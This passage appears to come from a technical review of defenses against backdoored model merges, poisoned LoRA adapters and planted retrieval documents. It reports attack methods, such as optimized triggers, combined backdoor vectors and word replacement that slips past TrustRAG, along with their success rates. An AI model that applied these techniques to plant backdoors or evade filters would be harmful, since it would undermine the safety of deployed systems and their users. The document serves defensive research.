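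Li and colleagues count this as a failed defense because the user wanted a merged model and got back one of the originals. But the attack also fails, since the harmful combination never forms. If the method kept the altered Tulu 3 model from the Llama 3 pair, the user would have a model that answers 3.1% of harmful requests instead of the merged pair's 81.0%. It would score 59.7% on the knowledge test MMLU, slightly above the merged pair's 58.2%. That might be acceptable to someone who mainly wanted a safe general model, but not to someone who needed the skills of both models. Either user would still be running a model that an attacker had altered.

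The lopsided weights could also serve as a warning that two models shouldn't be combined. It's unclear how reliable that warning would be, because Li and colleagues don't report which weights the method chooses for the unaltered models. Two unaltered models that merge badly might also produce lopsided weights.

Another option is to include a safety-trained model in the merge. Zhang and colleagues did this to stress-test RogueMerge, their attack that uses one poisoned model. The table shows how often merged models complied with harmful requests, averaged over four merging methods.

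| Poisoned model in the merge | Requests like the attacker's training data | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 27% |
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 3% | 39.9% |
| RogueMerge | 77.3% | 68.3% |

The safety model didn't stop an attacker who had prepared for merging. It may also have contributed little to the low rate in the second row, since merging by itself weakens ordinary attacks.

Pruning and unequal weights are no more dependable, since they weakened some TrojanMerge pairs much more than others. TIES can even make an attack more effective. With Zhang and colleagues' attack, compliance on the familiar kind of request was 92% under TIES and 76% under plain task arithmetic.

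### Merging in a restricted subspace

A more selective approach is to find the weight changes that a backdoor probably depends on and leave them out of the merge. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) propose one such method, Defense-Aware Merging, in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the method searches for a small change to the input images that misleads the merged model, and uses this as a stand-in. It then marks the weight changes that seem most responsible for the model's reaction, and separately marks those that make the tasks interfere with one another. It resets the marked entries to the base model's values and merges the models in the restricted subspace that remains. The method alternates between the two sets of marks because removing too much would also remove useful skills.

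The researchers merged six image classifiers, two of which had complete backdoors. With the best ordinary merging method, the attack worked on 70.8% of triggered images in the two backdoored tasks. The restricted merge reduced this to 64.5%, while average accuracy over all six tasks fell from 85.9% to 85.2%. With four backdoored models, the attack rate fell from 44.5% to 34.0%, with a similar loss of accuracy. The backdoors did not cause all of the remaining successes, since clean models also gave the attacker's label to 33.2% of triggered images in the first two tasks. But on one of those tasks, classifying satellite photos, the attack still worked 85.6% of the time.

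An older method, Fisher merging, had a lower attack success rate (59.6%) on the same two tasks, but its accuracy was only 76.3%. A defender can usually weaken a backdoor by damaging the model, so the attack success rate means little unless accuracy is also reported.

Yang and colleagues also found that a backdoor can spread to tasks whose own models are clean. A clean house-number classifier gave the attacker's label to 36.2% of triggered images. Plain averaging with the other models raised the rate on that task to 73.2%. Clearing one component therefore doesn't guarantee that its task stays safe after merging.

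None of these experiments involved a split backdoor. But the method searches the merged model, so it might detect a MergeBackdoor trigger that neither original model responds to. It seems less suited to TrojanMerge, which has no trigger for the stand-in to imitate.

### Subtracting a backdoor

In October 2025, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, applied task arithmetic to the backdoor itself. They define a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored model minus the weights of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task:

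V = W(backdoored) − W(clean).

Adding V to a clean model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the backdoor. A defender can't calculate the attacker's V without knowing the attack. But the defender can train a harmless backdoor of their own, with a plain white square as the trigger, and subtract that vector from the merge:

W = W₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ − μV,

where μ sets the strength of the subtraction.

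Pawlak and colleagues argue that removing one backdoor can affect another because of the kind of trigger that strong attacks on merging use. The attacker optimizes the trigger against the public base model, so it exploits a weakness that the model already has, and backdoors built this way resemble one another. Some of these triggers still misled merged models when the researchers had merged only clean models, so there was no poisoned component to find.

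They tested the defense on merges of one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones. On a 100-class version of the ImageNet photo collection, subtraction at μ = 0.3 reduced the BadMerging attack's success rate from 84.0% to 66.8% and accuracy from 85.9% to 85.5%. At μ = 0.5, the success rate fell to 50.7% and accuracy to 85.2%. But the researchers also built a stronger attack by combining five backdoor vectors and keeping only the entries whose signs agreed. Subtraction at μ = 0.3 reduced its success rate only from 99.99% to 99.83%.

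Pawlak and colleagues describe the defense as a simple baseline. It requires no knowledge of the attacker's trigger, data or target. However, they tested it on image models with one poisoned ingredient, and it assumes that the effects of weight changes roughly add up. A MergeBackdoor pair is built to break that assumption, because its backdoor comes from an interaction between two models. There is also no particular reason to expect that subtracting a white-square backdoor would restore a language model's refusals.

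### Retraining after the merge

The owner of a merged model can also try to repair it. Yang and colleagues tested three existing repair methods on merged image classifiers, all of which use small adversarial changes to look for weaknesses. When the merge included two backdoored models, the attack still worked about 73% of the time on the affected tasks after repair, which was no improvement on the best unrepaired merges.

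For language models, the closest evidence comes from Obidov and Guo, who compared their own defense with fine-tuning on clean examples, using 75 single adapters that each contained complete backdoors. Fine-tuning reduced the average rate at which triggered prompts produced the attacker's behavior from 97.4% to 9.1%, but the results varied a lot. On Llama 3, adapters meant to remove refusals still did so on 51.9% of triggered requests, down from 86.5%. Without the trigger, the rate rose from 2.6% to the same 51.9%, so fine-tuning had made the model equally unsafe with or without it.

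Training the merged model specifically to refuse harmful requests might avoid that problem. This should be easier for TrojanMerge than for many other backdoors, because the merged model misbehaves without a secret trigger, so any harmful request can serve as a training example. Li and colleagues didn't try it. If a merged model still needs a secret trigger, the training examples would probably lack it, and the model could learn to refuse harmful requests without the trigger while keeping the backdoor.

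Safety training can also activate a dormant backdoor, as it did in one of Chen and colleagues' altered models, so whoever retrains a model has to test it again afterward.

### Watching adapters while they run

LoRAScan, which Obidov and Guo published in August 2026, leaves the model unchanged and rejects suspicious prompts. An adapter's matrix A first compresses the model's internal signal to a short list of numbers, and B expands it again. LoRAScan measures the size of the compressed signal at each token of the prompt. If M is the largest value and ā the average over all tokens, the score at one place in the model is

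s = M × ln(1 + M/ā).

The score is high when the signal is strong and concentrated. For example, a peak of 8 with an average of 4 gives a score of about 8.8, while the same peak with an average of 1 gives about 17.6. A trigger tends to produce a high peak with a low average, because the adapter reacts strongly to a few tokens and little to the rest.

Before deployment, the defender runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of places where the score varies least, because unusual values stand out there. LoRAScan then puts the scores from those places on a common scale, averages them, and rejects any prompt whose average is far above the normal range. This method rejects 98.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 81.2% when using every place and 54.9% when using a random 5%.

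In the main test, the check rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of an equal number of clean ones. It takes about 30 milliseconds per prompt, plus 12 seconds of preparation for each adapter. The false alarms are more of a problem than the delay. If scores followed a bell curve, the chosen threshold would reject about one clean prompt in 1,000, but it rejected about 34 in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot that receives 100,000 clean prompts a day would reject about 3,400 of them.

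One of the five kinds of attack in the test used composite triggers, in which several keys have to appear in order. Obidov and Guo report the results for all five kinds together. LoRAScan missed 188 triggered prompts in total, and 2,495 of the prompts had composite triggers, so it rejected at least 92% of the composite ones even if they account for every miss. This is good evidence that LoRAScan works against a trigger split across a prompt, since it sees the whole prompt at once.

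Obidov and Guo's tests provide much less evidence about backdoors split between adapters, because they tested one adapter at a time. LoRAScan also needs the adapter's separate activations, which are unavailable once a user merges the adapter into the base model. A pair like Ding's poses a further difficulty because it removes refusals as soon as both adapters are loaded, without a trigger. LoRAScan looks for prompts that stand out from ordinary prompts on the same system, and harmful requests may not. In the tests on backdoors that remove refusals, it let through 97% to nearly 100% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. This was intended, because LoRAScan is meant to block backdoors and leave the model's other behavior alone, but with Ding's pair, harmful requests without a trigger are how an attacker exploits the backdoor.

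For such a pair, checking the answers makes more sense. A deployer could run a classifier such as Llama Guard 3 on every answer before the user sees it, and the location of the backdoor wouldn't matter. However, the deployer would pay for a second model, and classifiers sometimes disagree, as two did on Ding's tests. A check for harmful content would also miss a backdoor that makes the model give wrong but innocent-looking answers.

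### Filtering the retrieved documents

Filters that compare retrieved documents with one another can detect planted texts that look harmless separately, but they may also discard evidence the model needs. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy changes on two question collections with TrustRAG, a filter that removes unusually tight clusters of similar documents and documents that contradict what the model learned in training. HotpotQA is an older collection, and models can answer many of its questions from training alone. NeoQA is about fictional events, so a model has to rely on the documents. The table gives accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B without an attack.

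| Documents the model receives | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Everything retrieved | 29.1% | 49.1% |
| What TrustRAG leaves | 5.8% | 43.7% |
| None | 3.3% | 37.2% |

TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved NeoQA documents, although all of them were genuine, and accuracy fell almost to the level of a model with no documents. Accuracy stayed between 4.3% and 12.6% at every filter threshold the researchers tried. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG eliminated 5.4 of the 11.9 points that retrieval had added. A company's use of retrieval for its internal records is much like the NeoQA case, because the base model has never seen those records.

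The filter didn't fully stop a prepared attacker either. Jung and colleagues mixed false text with harmless text and replaced some of the harmless words so that the planted documents no longer formed a tight cluster. Their attack still worked on 29.1% of HotpotQA questions with TrustRAG in place, compared with 11.5% without the word replacement. Each planted document contained the false claim by itself, so this wasn't a split attack.

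Another filter in the same study takes much less computation and removes any document that nearly repeats the user's question. It had limited impact on ordinary accuracy and kept the success rates of three older attacks, which all copy the question into their documents, below 12%. It would probably remove both InceptionRAG documents, since they also copy the question. Leaving the question out would make them less likely to reach the model together. The attack by Jung and colleagues doesn't copy the question, and with this filter it worked on 75% to 78% of HotpotQA questions but at most 28% of MS MARCO questions.

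HODOR, the defense that Zhang and colleagues designed for InceptionRAG, prevents the model from connecting documents. The model answers the question separately from each document, and HODOR returns the most common answer. Two planted documents among ten then have little influence, and neither contains the complete argument. The attack became less successful in all of their tests, but accuracy on HotpotQA also fell markedly. Many legitimate questions also require connecting documents. To find out where a film's director was born, for instance, a model may need one document that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. HODOR can't distinguish a useful inference from a planted one, and it also has to run the model ten times for ten documents.

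### Signatures, records and loading limits

Li and colleagues end by calling for integrity verification, which usually means digital signatures. A signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. This would expose an altered Llama 2 model that an attacker passes off as Meta's original, because the attacker doesn't have Meta's signing key. It wouldn't expose the same model released under a new name, because the attacker can validly sign that file with their own key. Signatures are therefore more useful for deciding which components may be used together than which are safe.

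A strict rule would allow at most one component from outside a list of trusted suppliers. An attacker who isn't on the list could then get only half of a split backdoor into the system. The rule does nothing about a complete backdoor in that one component, but scanners handle that case best. Hardly anyone would notice the rule on an image-generation service where few requests combine adapters, but people who merge community models would lose most of what they do.

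A company can be less strict if it tests combinations before release. With 20 approved adapters, testing every pair takes about an hour and a half at 30 seconds each, and adding every set of three brings the total to about 11 hours. The software then has to refuse any combination that wasn't tested, including tested adapters at different strengths.

Records are mostly useful after someone discovers an attack. If a system logs the exact version of each component, the merge weights and the numerical precision, its owner can find out whether both halves of a newly reported backdoor were ever active together, and which answers they affected. A model uploaded as a single merged file should come with a list of the components used to make it. The uploader could lie about them, but if the merge was a simple average, a repository can repeat it and compare the result with the file. For merge methods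 that drop entries at random, the repository would also need the random seed.

With retrieval, the record has to cover the documents behind each answer and the people who wrote them. A system could admit at most one document per prompt from contributors without a track record, which would separate the halves of an InceptionRAG pair unless the attacker already had an established account. This limit would also reduce the influence of honest new contributors. The record would need to identify the author of the particular edit, not just the website, because Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit sites such as Wikipedia.
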